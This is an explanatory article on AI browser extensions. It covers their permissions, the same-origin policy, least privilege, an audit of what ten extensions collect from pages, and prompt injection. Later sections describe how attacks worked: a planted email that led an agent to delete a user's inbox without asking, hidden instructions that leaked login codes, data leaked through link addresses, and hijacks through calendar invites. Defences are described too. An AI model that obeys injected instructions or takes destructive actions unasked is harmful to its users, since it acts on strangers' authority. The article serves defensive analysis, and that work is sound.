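# Least-privilege design for AI browser extensions: site restrictions, pausing access and continuous page reading

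## How an AI browser extension gets access to web pages

An AI browser extension is an add-on to a web browser, such as Chrome or Firefox, that passes the content of web pages to a large language model. People use these extensions to summarise articles, answer questions about the page they are viewing or draft replies to email. Some extensions also click, type and move between pages on the user's behalf. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular AI assistant extensions for Chrome, the largest of which, Sider, had about four million installations.

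An AI browser extension has to read a page to work with it, and many vendors request access to every page on every site. With that access, page content can leave the browser for places the user never intended, and text on a page can steer the model. To limit these risks, vendors, browser makers and employers use lists of permitted sites, access that stays off until the user clicks, and approval of individual actions.

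### One request, from click to answer

An extension is a small bundle of web code with a manifest, the file in which the developer declares what the extension may do. The user usually sees a side panel, a strip beside the web page with a box for questions. A content script is extension code that runs inside the web page and can read and change it. The service worker runs in the background, has no page of its own, and handles events and most of the traffic with the outside world. Copes explains in *Extension foundations*, a tutorial for programmers, that Chrome starts the worker when an event arrives and does not keep it alive, although Vekaria and colleagues describe it as always running.

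Suppose the user has a news article open and clicks "Summarise this page". In a typical design, this follows:

1. The side panel sends a message to the service worker, through the channels that Google's *Message passing* documents for communication between an extension's parts.
2. The worker needs a content script in the article's tab. The developer may have listed address patterns in the manifest, in which case Chrome loaded the script when the page opened. Otherwise the worker injects one now.
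3. The content script collects the article from the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's live, structured representation of the page, and hands the text to the worker.
4. The worker sends the text, the user's request and some metadata to the vendor's server.
5. The server adds the vendor's own standing instructions and forwards everything to a language model, often one that another company runs.
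6. The answer comes back through the vendor's server and appears in the panel.

Nine of the ten extensions that Vekaria and colleagues audited answered through their vendors' servers. The exception, ChatGPT for Google, required users to link their own OpenAI account, and the browser then sent queries straight to OpenAI's site. When an extension uses its vendor's server, two companies may handle the article before the user sees the summary.

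Chrome runs content scripts and the page's own scripts in separate "isolated worlds", each with its own variables. Google's *Content scripts* gives the example of a page and an extension that both define a variable named `greeting`, one as "hello" and the other as "hola". Clicking the page's button produces both greetings, because neither script can overwrite the other's variable. Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, wrote that the separation prevents privileges from leaking accidentally between programs. This isolation protects the extension's code from the page's code, but both still share one DOM, so the content script can read any text there, whoever wrote it.

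### What the model receives

A developer has to turn the page into text or an image before a model can use it, and the choice of format affects what information the model can get from the page.

Text from the DOM is the most complete record of the words on a page. It can include words the user cannot see, such as the contents of a collapsed menu or white text on a white background. It leaves out text inside images and gives little information about layout, so a model may choose a button that a pop-up covers.

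The accessibility tree is a simplified outline that browsers build for screen readers. It lists headings, links, buttons and form fields by role and name. If a developer has labelled a generic box as a button, the tree lists it as a button, which the HTML tag alone would not show. However, Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that the tree omits hidden form fields, although the browser submits them with the rest of the form.

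A screenshot shows the model roughly what the user sees, including pictures, charts, colours and the position of everything on the screen. It does not normally show where a link leads or what is further down the page. To click on something, the model gives its coordinates, whereas with a text view it gives an identifier that the surrounding software has attached to the element.

The browser's debugging interface is the most powerful of these routes. Google built Chrome's for web developers, and an extension with the `debugger` permission can attach to a tab and send commands. Google's *chrome.debugger* lists the areas these commands cover, including the DOM, the accessibility tree, storage, network traffic, and mouse and keyboard input. An extension can therefore use the interface to get the other views of a page, along with the data the page exchanges with its server, which no picture or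 outline of the page contains. Claude in Chrome, an extension from the AI company Anthropic, uses the `scripting` permission to read page text and `debugger` to click, type and take screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*.

Plain text and screenshots do not reliably show who wrote what, and this shared weakness matters more than their individual gaps. Web pages mix material from many parties. In Iqbal's example, once software has processed a page, a third party's advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just text. The browser's own records help only partly. In the 1,270 real pages Iqbal examined, the browser's standard attribution credited the site with 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or modified.

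### Origins, and how an extension gets past them

Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. For `http://normal-website.com/example/`, the example in PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)*, the scheme is `http`, the host is `normal-website.com` and the port is 80. The IETF standard *RFC 6454* (2011) describes the origin as a common unit of authority, which browsers use to keep malicious sites from interfering with harmless ones. They do this mainly through the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin reading data that belongs to another. For example, a script on a recipe site cannot read the user's webmail, even when the inbox is open in the next tab.

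Extensions get access to web pages through host permissions. The developer declares these in the manifest as address patterns, which can cover a single site or, with a pattern such as `https://*/*`, every HTTPS site. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, a host permission helps an extension inject content scripts on demand, read the addresses and titles of tabs, read cookies, and monitor or alter network requests on the sites it covers. Some of these also require another permission.

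A host permission also exempts the service worker from the same-origin policy. Google's *Cross-origin network requests* explains that the worker can contact any site for which the extension has permission, while a content script's requests remain subject to the policy of the page it runs in. In a 2022 article on extension privileges, the security researcher Palant pointed out that an extension with access to all sites can therefore use an open Gmail session to download every email, or send one in the user's name, without anything showing on the screen.

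An AI extension can combine text from different sites without making a cross-origin request. If a user has a bank and a forum open in separate tabs, the extension's content script in each tab can read that page and send its text to the same worker, which can put both texts into one prompt. The same-origin policy still stops the two pages from reading each other, but it doesn't limit what the extension does with text it has already read.

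Careless extension code can let a web page use the extension's access to other sites. Google's documentation warns against having the extension's worker fetch any address a content script sends it, because a malicious page may be able to forge the message and receive another site's data. It is safer for the worker to accept only a small piece of information, such as a product number, and build the address itself.

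Chrome warns the user about broad permissions before installing an extension. For access to all sites, Google's *Declare permissions and warn users* gives the warning as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". An extension can still have access to more sites than its manifest lists under host permissions, because neither content scripts declared in the manifest nor the debugging interface needs a separate host permission. Google's *Permissions list* does give a warning for the debugging interface, which covers all data on all websites.

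Once the user grants a permission, the grant tends to last. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a design document from the open-source project behind Chrome, distinguishes the permissions an extension holds now from those the user has granted and not revoked. An extension can drop an optional permission and later take it back without a new prompt. Chrome disables an updated extension that needs more than the user has granted, but it checks this by comparing warning messages, so an extension that already has access to all sites can add a named site in an update without Chrome asking the user again.

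### Least privilege

The standard objection to such broad grants rests on the principle of least privilege. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder included it in 1975 among eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also means that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the few programs that held it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

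A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access by default and require a reason for each permission. They argued that a faulty rule for granting access tends to block the program, which someone soon reports, while a faulty rule for denying access tends to let the program in, which may go unnoticed. They also saw that withdrawing access in the middle of a task may disrupt the work, but letting the task finish may expose the data the owner wants to protect. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

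How much access an AI extension needs depends on how its job is defined. Summarising one article requires access to one page for a few seconds, while helping the user anywhere on the web, as a vendor would describe the product, requires access to every page all the time. Palant saw neither malice nor incompetence in most broad requests and defended them on practical grounds, arguing that an extension that works on only a handful of sites rarely becomes popular. In Palant's survey, 19.1% of all extensions requested access to every site, compared with 33.7% of those with at least 10,000 users. Chrome offers temporary access to the current tab on a click, which suits a summary better than a tool that must work unprompted.

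*Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Felt and colleagues, 2010) applied least privilege to browser extensions. At the time, a Firefox extension ran with all the powers of the user's account, so it could read or write any file and start other programs. In a small sample of 25 popular Firefox extensions, 88% needed less than the full set of privileges, and 76% used programming interfaces more powerful than their tasks required, which made the excess privileges hard to remove.

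Google adopted Barth and colleagues' extension design for Chrome. Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, summarise it as isolation between websites and extensions, a division of privileges within each extension, and a permission system. The content script, which touches untrusted pages, has few privileges, and the background code has the rest. Barth and colleagues were concerned with malicious websites exploiting bugs in well-meaning developers' code. Their design does not determine what happens when the background code sends a page's text to a language model and then acts on the reply.

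The permission system is also the main difference between an extension and an AI browser, which is a browser with a built-in language-model assistant, such as Perplexity's Comet. Chrome controls which sites an extension can access, and the user can narrow that access in Chrome's settings without the vendor's cooperation. In an AI browser, the assistant is part of the program that enforces the rules, so the user depends on whatever limits the browser's maker has built in. Those limits can be useful. For example, Iqbal reports that Chrome's built-in agent hides frames (documents embedded in a page) whose origins are unrelated to the task.

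### Leakage, prompt injection and the parties behind them

Leakage means that page content reaches a party the user did not intend to share it with. In the audit by Vekaria and colleagues, the extension Merlin collected and shared a Social Security number entered on a US tax website.

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions in the content it reads as if they came from the user. Iqbal reports that hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments have caused deployed agents to give away users' one-time login codes and credit card numbers.

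Four parties can bring about one or both of these. The vendor is the best placed, since it wrote the software and usually receives the page content. Vekaria and colleagues therefore treat the extension itself as the adversary. Anyone who contributes to a page can also write text for the model to find, including advertisers, commenters and suppliers of embedded scripts who do not own the page. Iqbal's analysis assumes an honest site with a hostile contributor.

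Another extension in the same browser can also interfere. Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2017), in *CrossFire*, showed that one older Firefox extension could use another's capabilities in an attack, because the browser did not isolate them from one another. Chrome's isolated worlds stop extensions from sharing variables, but extensions with access to the same page still share its DOM, so a second extension can plant text there for the AI extension to collect.

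The last party is anyone who takes over the extension, for instance by exploiting a flaw in its code or gaining control of its updates. The intruder needs no new permission from the user, because they can use the permissions the extension already has.

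## What these extensions read, when they read it and where it goes

The amount of data a careless vendor or an intruder can obtain depends on what the extension collects and how often. An extension that copies every page the user opens exposes far more than one that reads a single article when the user clicks, even if Chrome has given both the same permission.

### What counts as continuous reading

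Several things usually happen before a language model sees a page, and people often treat them as one.

An extension needs permission to read a page, but it may have permission for every site and use it on very few. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an extension that lets the Codex agent work in the user's own browser. The extension has permission to read and change all data on all websites, but by default Codex asks the user before it interacts with a new site.

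The extension's code also has to run on the page. Some extensions load a content script on every page just to draw a button beside each text box. This script could copy the page at any moment, but it collects nothing while it waits for a click.

An extension may then send page data to a server, though not always for a model to process. Two of the extensions that Vekaria and colleagues audited sent page addresses to Mixpanel, an analytics company that helps developers track how people use their software.

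Finally, software passes the content to a model, which usually runs on a server, although Google has been testing a way for developers to use its Gemini Nano model inside Chrome. A local model can summarise a page without the text leaving the computer.

Continuous reading means collecting page content as the user browses, without a request for each page. Reading on request means collecting a page only after the user asks for something that needs it. Broad permission alone does not count as continuous reading, nor does a script that sits idle on every page. An extension that saved a copy of each page on the user's computer would be reading continuously, even if it sent the copies nowhere.

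These are worth separating because the two main risks arise at different points. The vendor can leak or misuse page content only if the content reaches its server. A hidden instruction can work only if it reaches a model, whether that model runs on a server or on the user's laptop.

### From every page to one page at a time

Products differ in what triggers collection. The broadest collect from whatever the user opens. The clearest current example from a large vendor is OpenAI's Computer History, a desktop feature rather than an extension. It captures activity in apps and websites the user has chosen, so that ChatGPT can later find, for instance, a document from the day before. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, the feature is off until the user turns it on, and the user can pause it. Atlas, the AI browser OpenAI shut down in August 2026, had optional "browser memories",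 which the company described as facts and insights from the user's browsing, without the full content of pages.

Some assistants act less often, when a particular event triggers them. In the audit by Vekaria and colleagues, Sider and the smaller extension Copilot: AI Assistant generated an answer whenever the user ran a Google search. Three others, Monica, ChatGPT for Google and Merlin, sometimes answered automatically and sometimes waited for the user. Merlin also sent its server the top ten Google results, with their addresses and the text Google displayed. Someone who searches for a medical symptom with such an extension installed may therefore tell a second company about it without having asked that company anything.

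Other assistants start reading when the user opens a panel. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that opening the side panel causes Claude to take screenshots of the active tab. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* says that opening the browser's built-in assistant or starting a new chat shares the current tab by default, though the user can turn this default off. It is debatable whether opening a panel counts as a request. The user has clicked to open it, but a person who does so to ask for a recipe while a bank statement is on the screen has not asked for help with the statement.

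The extensions that read least look at a page only when a question calls for it. Five of the ten audited extensions waited for the user to invoke them. ChatGPT's Chrome extension had about seven million users in October 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. It can look through the open tabs when the user mentions Chrome in a message. If the user names one tab, it reads only that page, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT peut désormais interagir avec vos onglets de Chrome*.

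Reading pages only on request is a weaker limit when the assistant can also act, because one request can lead it to read many pages. DoBrowser, a commercial Chrome extension that *GapLeak* (2026) examines, reads the current page at every turn before choosing an action. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the best sushi restaurant nearby, check a calendar and book a table, which leads the agent through the calendar and many sites the user never named. Claude in Chrome can also repeat a task daily or weekly, so a single request may still cause it to read pages months later.

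### An audit of ten extensions

In March 2025, Vekaria and colleagues published the most detailed measurement of what AI extensions take from pages. They chose the ten most popular Chrome extensions that could answer beside Google's search results, chat about a web page and summarise it. They tested each extension on 20 popular websites, each of a different kind, for a total of 200 experiments. Ten sites were public, including CNN, Wikipedia and Amazon. The other ten were private, including Gmail, Slack, Chase bank and a university health portal, and the researchers logged in to these with their own accounts.

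Browsers encrypt most of their traffic, so the researchers routed Chrome through Mitmproxy, a program that sits between the browser and the internet and decrypts the traffic. They began each experiment with a fresh browser profile. They then opened a page, such as the record of a particular visit on the health portal, clicked the extension's summary button and asked a follow-up question about something on the page. They asked the question partly to test whether the assistant would recognise sensitive material and decline.

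On the health portal, assistants answered questions on everything from patient details to the entire medical history. Assessment scores, exam results and overall grades from Canvas, a teaching platform, also went to vendors' servers. Merlin, MaxAI, ChatGPT for Google and Monica extracted content on all 20 sites, and their haul included email addresses and whole email threads. Harpa collected the full DOM on every site. (The paper's conclusion says the same of Copilot, while its results name only Harpa.)

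Merlin was the only extension that recorded what the user had typed into forms, which is how it collected the Social Security number from the US tax agency's refund page. This is more serious than copying a page's text, because a form can hold details the user has not yet sent even to the website.

The table below compares the ten extensions. Its last column shows whether the developer had declared in the Chrome Web Store that the extension collected website content.

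| Extension | When it responded | What it took from pages | Declared website content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | Automatically on a search | Page content | Yes |
| Copilot: AI Assistant | Automatically on a search | Page content | No |
| Monica | Mixed | Content on all 20 sites | No |
| ChatGPT for Google | Mixed | Content on all 20 sites | No |
| Merlin | Mixed | Content on all 20 sites, and form entries | No |
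| MaxAI | On request | Content on all 20 sites | No |
| Harpa | On request | Full DOM on all 20 sites | Yes |
| Wiseone | On request | Page content, with consent for each new site | Yes |
| TinaMind | On request | Part of the visible page | No |
| Perplexity | On request | The page's address | No |

Two US privacy laws, HIPAA and FERPA, cover health and student records, but they mainly bind institutions such as hospitals, insurers and schools. Here, the person the records were about had opened them and asked for a summary, so Vekaria and colleagues' conclusion that collecting them clearly violated the two laws is doubtful. The measurements still show that most of these extensions handled a medical record much like a news article.

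Some extensions also sent data to companies other than their vendors. Merlin sent the user's questions, word for word, to Google Analytics, and both Merlin and Sider sent it identifiers for the user or the chat. TinaMind sent identifiers to a different Google address, where Google can use shared cookies to connect them with a person's activity on its other services. Harpa and MaxAI sent Mixpanel the URLs of the page and the one that had led to it. A URL alone can reveal an illness or a job search.

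### Evidence against constant monitoring

In the same audit, Vekaria and colleagues found that none of the ten extensions passively monitored ordinary browsing, such as scrolling, clicking and moving between pages, though all ten had the access to do so. They started collecting page content when the user invoked the assistant or, for some extensions, ran a search.

Harpa and MaxAI reported analytics events to Mixpanel, including one named "page_view", and page addresses left the browser in tests where the researchers mainly browsed. However, each of those tests ended with questions to the assistant, so the addresses may have been sent only then.

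Perplexity's extension could produce a useful summary of a page without access to the user's copy. It sent the page's address to Perplexity, whose server fetched the page separately. The server wasn't logged in as the user, so it received only what any stranger would see. This works well for news articles but not for emails. It also doesn't protect private documents that are open to anyone with the link, because the server can use the address to fetch their contents.

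Wiseone asked for consent on each new site before working there. Both Wiseone and Perplexity declined to discuss a pornographic page, but each then suggested links to more pornography.

In other cases a technical limitation accidentally protected the user's privacy. All ten extensions gave poor answers about Netflix, Tinder, Chase and the adult site, omitting or misreporting details such as transaction amounts and the last digits of a bank card. The researchers found that the extensions failed to capture the shadow DOM, which developers use to keep part of a page separate from the rest, so better extraction code would remove this protection.

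### Whether the extensions built profiles

An extension that reads a page once may retain information from it. To test this, Vekaria and colleagues invented a rich man from southern California, born in 1989, who liked equestrian sports. They revealed his location, age, gender, wealth and interests in different ways, then asked each assistant yes-or-no questions such as "Am I rich?" They also asked for three holiday activities, to see whether any involved horses. They asked these questions in the same tab and again in a new one, ran each test three times, and took the majority answer.

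When the researchers revealed the traits through searches, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider picked up all five and used them in a new tab. Harpa picked them up but did not retain them in the new tab, while Perplexity and TinaMind showed no sign of a profile. The searches contained sentences such as "I live in Beverly Hills", and where a search produced no automatic answer, the researchers typed the sentence into the assistant's own chat. Remembering what a user has just said is roughly what many users want from an assistant, so these results are less worrying than they may sound.

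The browsing test is more relevant to continuous reading. The researchers visited ten pages that hinted at the same traits, scrolled and clicked on links, but did not use the assistant until they asked it questions at the end. Sider and Monica answered yes on age and interests, but they had given the same two answers in a control test with no hints. Copilot's answers showed no knowledge of the traits after browsing alone. After the researchers had it summarise the same ten pages, it answered correctly on location and interests, even in a new tab. Copilot therefore seems to have added to its profile when asked for a summary, but not when the researchers merely visited a page.

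MaxAI was the main exception. It got age and interests right after browsing, which it did not do in the control. After browsing with summaries, which gave it more information, it got none of the yes-or-no questions right, although it did suggest a holiday activity with horses. Because the results are so uneven, the apparent profile may be due to chance.

Chat history is a more direct route for old page content. Harpa and Copilot stored the user's entire chat history in a browser database that survives a restart, and sent all of it to their servers with every new question. If an earlier answer summarised a medical record, they would send that summary with a later question about train times.

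### How far the audit reaches

The researchers asked for a summary on every page, including pages where a cautious user never would. The 200 experiments therefore measure what an extension collects when someone invokes it, not how often people invoke it with a medical record on the screen. The traffic logs end at the vendor's server, so they don't show how long the vendor kept the data or, for most of the extensions, what it forwarded to the company running the model. The tested versions date from early 2025, before the largest AI companies had moved into this market.

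Researchers have since focused on related questions. Ukani and colleagues tested eight browser agents and found 30 privacy vulnerabilities, with at least one in each product. The eight included Anthropic's extension, under its earlier name Claude for Chrome, which was the only one built solely as an extension. The study measured what websites could learn through the agent, not how much page content reached the vendor. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) analysed the network traffic of 20 popular chatbots and cites Vekaria and colleagues on browser extensions. Most public information about what the newer extensions collect and store comes from their vendors.

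### What vendors say they keep

According to Anthropic, anything visible in a tab where Claude is working appears in the screenshots and becomes part of the conversation. If an email inbox is open, a screenshot captures the names and subject lines around the message the user wanted help with, which a text extract could leave out.

Anthropic saves side-panel sessions to the user's history, so closing the tab does not delete them. It says sessions are tied to the user's account, not to a particular machine, so someone can start one in Chrome and continue it on a phone. In the panel's default mode, an automated safety check reviews Claude's actions before they run. The check can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check, so page content may be stored there too.

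Anthropic advises people not to open the extension while viewing sensitive information, and to consider using a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. This is sensible, but it relies on users to remember what is on the screen before they click the extension's icon.

OpenAI says it keeps no separate, complete record of what its Codex extension does in Chrome. It stores browsing activity only when that activity becomes part of the task's context, which includes screenshots, summaries and any page text Codex reads. Codex can also look at the user's browsing history, but it must ask each time, and the user cannot grant permanent access. If the user has turned on the Memories setting, Codex can also use saved memories while it works in the browser.

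These policies rule out a running log of everything the user visits, but they do not limit how much enters the assistant's context. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) explains that the assistant in an AI browser keeps a history of what it has observed, so data from one page can remain available after the assistant moves to another.

An assistant may also read more than the tab contains. Google notes that when a user shares a Google Docs page with Gemini in Chrome, Gemini may retrieve the entire document directly from the user's Workspace account. A user who expects to share only what is on screen could therefore underestimate what the assistant receives.

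Deleting what an assistant has learned can be difficult. After Atlas closed, OpenAI told former users that the browser's memories were separate from ChatGPT's and that deleting ChatGPT conversations would not delete Atlas data. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the memory of five assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in June and July 2026 by entering invented personal details into about 3,800 conversations. On average, the memory users could inspect showed around 20% fewer personal attributes than the assistants had stored, and all five still revealed some details after deletion.

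Jarin and colleagues found that some assistants stored more about users when they pasted text into a chat that happened to contain a word such as "remember". The increase was 25% for Microsoft's Copilot and 15% for Claude. Web pages often contain such words, so an assistant that reads pages could plausibly respond the same way, but the study did not test page reading.

### What developers declare

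Few of the hundreds of smaller extensions have a detailed policy or have had their traffic tested, so the best available overview comes from counting what developers declare. Incogni, which sells a service for removing personal data from the internet, reviewed 442 AI extensions for Chrome in its 2026 report. It found that 52% collected some form of user data, according to Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions*. tbreak lists website content as the most common type, at 31.4%, followed by personally identifiable information at 29.2%.

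Incogni's *Ranking AI-Powered Chrome Extensions by Privacy Risk in 2025* counts how many of the store's nine categories of personal data developers marked as collected. This reliance on developers' own disclosures is a larger problem than Incogni's commercial interest in public concern about privacy. The researchers acknowledged that several translation tools' claims to collect nothing could not be checked without the source code.

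The earlier audit found that such declarations can be inaccurate. Only three of its ten extensions declared that they collected website content, a share close to Incogni's 31.4%. Merlin and Monica did not declare it, but both sent page content to their servers. Perplexity declared no data collection at all but sent users' questions and page addresses to its server. Harpa told users on its store page that it did not collect or sell their data, but its formal declaration listed website content and browsing history. If developers in Incogni's larger sample were no more careful, Incogni's figure of 52% is probably too low.

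The 52% figure is also not evidence of a trend. ChannelNews' *Serious Privacy Concerns Over Chrome Browsers’ AI Extensions* reports that Incogni's previous count found 67% of extensions collected data, but that count covered only 238 extensions. The fall could reflect better behaviour, a different mix of products or less candid developers. The figure is also a poor guide to extensions built to steal, because their makers have no reason to declare anything truthfully. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) identified 154 previously unreported malicious extensions among 5,551 AI-themed ones.

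A full declaration can be just as hard to interpret. Clubic lists nine categories of data that OpenAI declares for its ChatGPT extension, including health, financial and authentication details. These are all the categories the store offers. The declaration is probably honest, since the extension can read any page its user has open. But the form covers only which kinds of data an extension handles, so an extension that reads one tab on request could have the same declaration as one that copies every page all day.

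## How reading a page exposes the assistant to hidden instructions

The harm an injected instruction can do depends largely on whether the assistant can only write an answer or can also click and type in the user's accounts.

### From an email to a deleted inbox

In August 2025, Anthropic began a trial of its Chrome extension with 1,000 users and published *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, which describes an attack that had worked in testing. A malicious email, made to look like it came from the user's employer, asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was needed. Claude read it while processing the inbox and deleted the user's emails without asking.

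The attacker needed no flaw in the browser or the email service, because the extension takes every one of these steps in normal use.

First, the email enters the model's context, which is all the text and images the model processes to produce its next output. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the model opens an email by making a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to act, and receives the email's content as a tool result. The context then holds Anthropic's standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email.

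Next, the model works out what to do from everything in its context. Developers mark where each part begins and ends, and they train models to give the user's request priority over text in a tool result. But the model processes all of it as one sequence, and this priority is a learned tendency, not a rule that other software enforces. Developers can't strip out every instruction, because ordinary pages contain many, such as recipes, directions for filling in a form, or a colleague's request to move a meeting, and sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow them.

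Help Net Security's *Prompt injection is becoming the XSS of the web agent era* (2026) reports a comparison between prompt injection and cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone plants a script on a trusted site and visitors' browsers run it. Websites defend against this by checking visitors' submissions for code, but a product review that gives an assistant malicious instructions in plain English contains no code to detect.

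Finally, the model makes another tool call, such as a click on "Delete", and the extension carries it out in the user's browser. The user is logged in there, so the email service receives what looks like a normal request from the account's owner. The same-origin policy doesn't help, since the hostile email and the deleted ones are on the same site.

The "mailbox hygiene" email was in plain view, and a person might have obeyed it too. Attackers can also put instructions where people rarely look. Anthropic tested attacks that used invisible form fields, web addresses and tab titles. On a small set of four such browser-specific attack types, new safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

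### Assistants that answer and assistants that act

If an assistant can only answer questions, an injected instruction can change only what it writes. The simplest harm is a false answer. A seller could hide text on a product page that makes the assistant leave a safety recall out of its summary, and the user might then buy the product.

The answer can also leak data. An injected instruction may get the model to add a link whose address contains something from the conversation, such as a booking number. If the user clicks the link, the attacker's server receives that number. If the side panel loads images automatically, an image's address can leak the data without a click. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without any action by the user.

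An assistant that can act on pages gives an attacker far more ways to do harm than one that only reads them. In a November 2025 article on prompt injection, Anthropic listed opening addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files among the actions attackers can exploit. Even an assistant that is only allowed to open pages can leak data by opening an address that contains it, and an assistant that works across several sites can carry text from one site to another.

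### Does reading more pages mean more exposure?

Critics of continuous reading often argue that an assistant that reads more pages is more exposed to prompt injection. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Some of the pages people visit contain text meant to hijack an assistant.
2. The extension passes every page it reads to a model.
3. The model follows some of the hostile instructions it receives.
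4. When it does, the assistant can cause harm.
5. The extra pages a continuous reader collects are about as likely to be hostile as the pages a user would have chosen to share.

There is little doubt that reading a page can expose the assistant to hidden instructions. Anthropic counts every web page, and every embedded document, advertisement and script that a page loads, as a possible source of them. It is much less certain how often these sources contain an attack.

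Some extensions read page text without sending it to a model. That text can leak, but it can't inject instructions unless a model later processes it. This may happen if the extension retrieves a saved page to answer a question, perhaps weeks after the user closed the tab.

Vendors' tests support the third premise, although their figures vary widely. The fourth premise depends on what the assistant can do when it reads the page. If a model reads pages in the background only to build a searchable index, and has no tools and no way to contact other sites, an attacker can gain little beyond the index. The same page is more dangerous if the assistant reads it in the middle of a task, when it can send email.

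The fifth premise could be wrong in either direction. The extra pages may be safer than average, because people often ask for summaries of unfamiliar pages but do much of their daily browsing on the same few work tools and news sites. Or they may be riskier, because background reading also takes in spam, advertisements and comment threads that the user would never have asked about.

The argument therefore holds when a model reads the extra pages and the assistant can access private data or useful tools. It doesn't apply to every extension that copies pages.

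### The arithmetic, with invented numbers

Let *q* be the share of pages that contain a hostile instruction, *s* the chance that such an instruction succeeds once the model reads it, and *n* the number of pages the model reads in a year. The chance of a successful attack from any one page is *qs*. If pages are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* pages pass without a successful attack is (1 − *qs*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is:

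1 − (1 − *qs*)^*n*

Suppose, using invented values, that one page in 10,000 is hostile and 1% of hostile pages succeed, so that *qs* is one in a million. An assistant that reads continuously and covers 50,000 pages a year, or about 137 a day, has a 4.9% chance of at least one successful attack. One that reads 2,500 pages a year on request, or about seven a day, has a 0.25% chance. Among a million users, continuous reading would lead to roughly 49,000 victims a year, compared with 2,500 for reading on request.

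When these chances are small, the result is close to *n* × *q* × *s*. Making the model 20 times harder to attack would therefore protect people about as well as reading a twentieth as many pages. Reading less has a practical advantage, because a developer can count pages exactly, but nobody knows *s* for attacks that don't exist yet. It also reduces leakage, which making the model more resistant does not.

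### Where independence fails

People return to the same sites, so their page views are not independent, and 50,000 of them may involve only a few hundred places where a stranger could plant text.

Successful attacks also tend to cluster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test with ten attempts in each of 110 browser environments. Of the 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded, all in 10 environments. If the attempts had been independent, about 26 environments would have had at least one success. Some attacks work repeatedly on a given model, while others rarely do. For the same average success rate, clustering makes any particular user less likely to suffer a successful attack, but it lets one effective attack hit many people at once, as in Anthropic's example of a single email sent to a thousand inboxes.

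The formula fails most seriously when an attacker targets one person. Someone who wants a particular company's files can send an employee an email or a calendar invitation instead of waiting for them to visit a hostile page. The assistant will read that message when the employee asks about the day's meetings, so *q* is effectively 1. With the same invented 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Reading only on request would hardly help, because the employee did ask the assistant to read the inbox.

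In tests, attacks succeeded more often when they were repeated. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical computer environment succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. Anthropic's system card says, however, that real attackers usually don't know how the target's assistant is set up, and that each further attempt increases the risk of detection.

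Researchers from the security company Zenity showed in August 2026 that such attacks can still work on real products. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, they planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts, and took control of four AI browsers and the Claude extension. They made the extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge and add files to the user's Google Drive. The extension could also get into accounts protected by a second login step by waiting for the emailed one-time code. These were demonstrations by specialists, so they don't show how often criminals succeed.

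Reading fewer pages protects mainly against attacks scattered across the web. The risk from a targeted attack depends more on whether the assistant reads places where outsiders can add text, and on what the assistant can do after reading it.

### How vendors try to stop injected instructions

Anthropic's first defence is training, in which it shows the model simulated web pages containing injected instructions and rewards it for recognising and refusing them. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library it uses to train later models and safeguards.

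A content classifier is a separate program that scans incoming material for likely injections. Anthropic says it scans all untrusted content that enters the context, including hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. Its more recent classifiers, which it calls probes, examine tool results before Claude acts on them. If a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. A detection therefore does not always block the page, and the model still has to respond sensibly to the warning.

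Another classifier, rather than the user, checks each action Claude is about to take against the user's request. Anthropic argues in its system card that the two kinds of classifier reinforce each other because one examines the model's input and the other its output, so an attack has to get past both.

How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If each missed one attack in ten (another invented figure), one in a hundred would get past both if their failures were independent, and one in ten if they missed exactly the same attacks. Their different positions make complete overlap unlikely, but an attack that closely resembles the user's request could plausibly evade both. For example, a hostile request to delete emails looks much less out of place when the user has asked the assistant to tidy the inbox.

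A group at UC Berkeley built Prismata, a system that tries to remove untrusted text before the model sees it. According to Help Net Security, Prismata decides whether a button, link or form field belongs to the user's task by looking only at the chain of page elements that contains it, almost all of which developers write. In more than 90,000 samples of untrusted content, only about 1.2% sat in a chain leading to something the agent could click or fill in. Prismata inspects these chains layer by layer and, when it finds a sign of untrusted content such as a "Reviews" heading, removes what lies below or makes it read-only.

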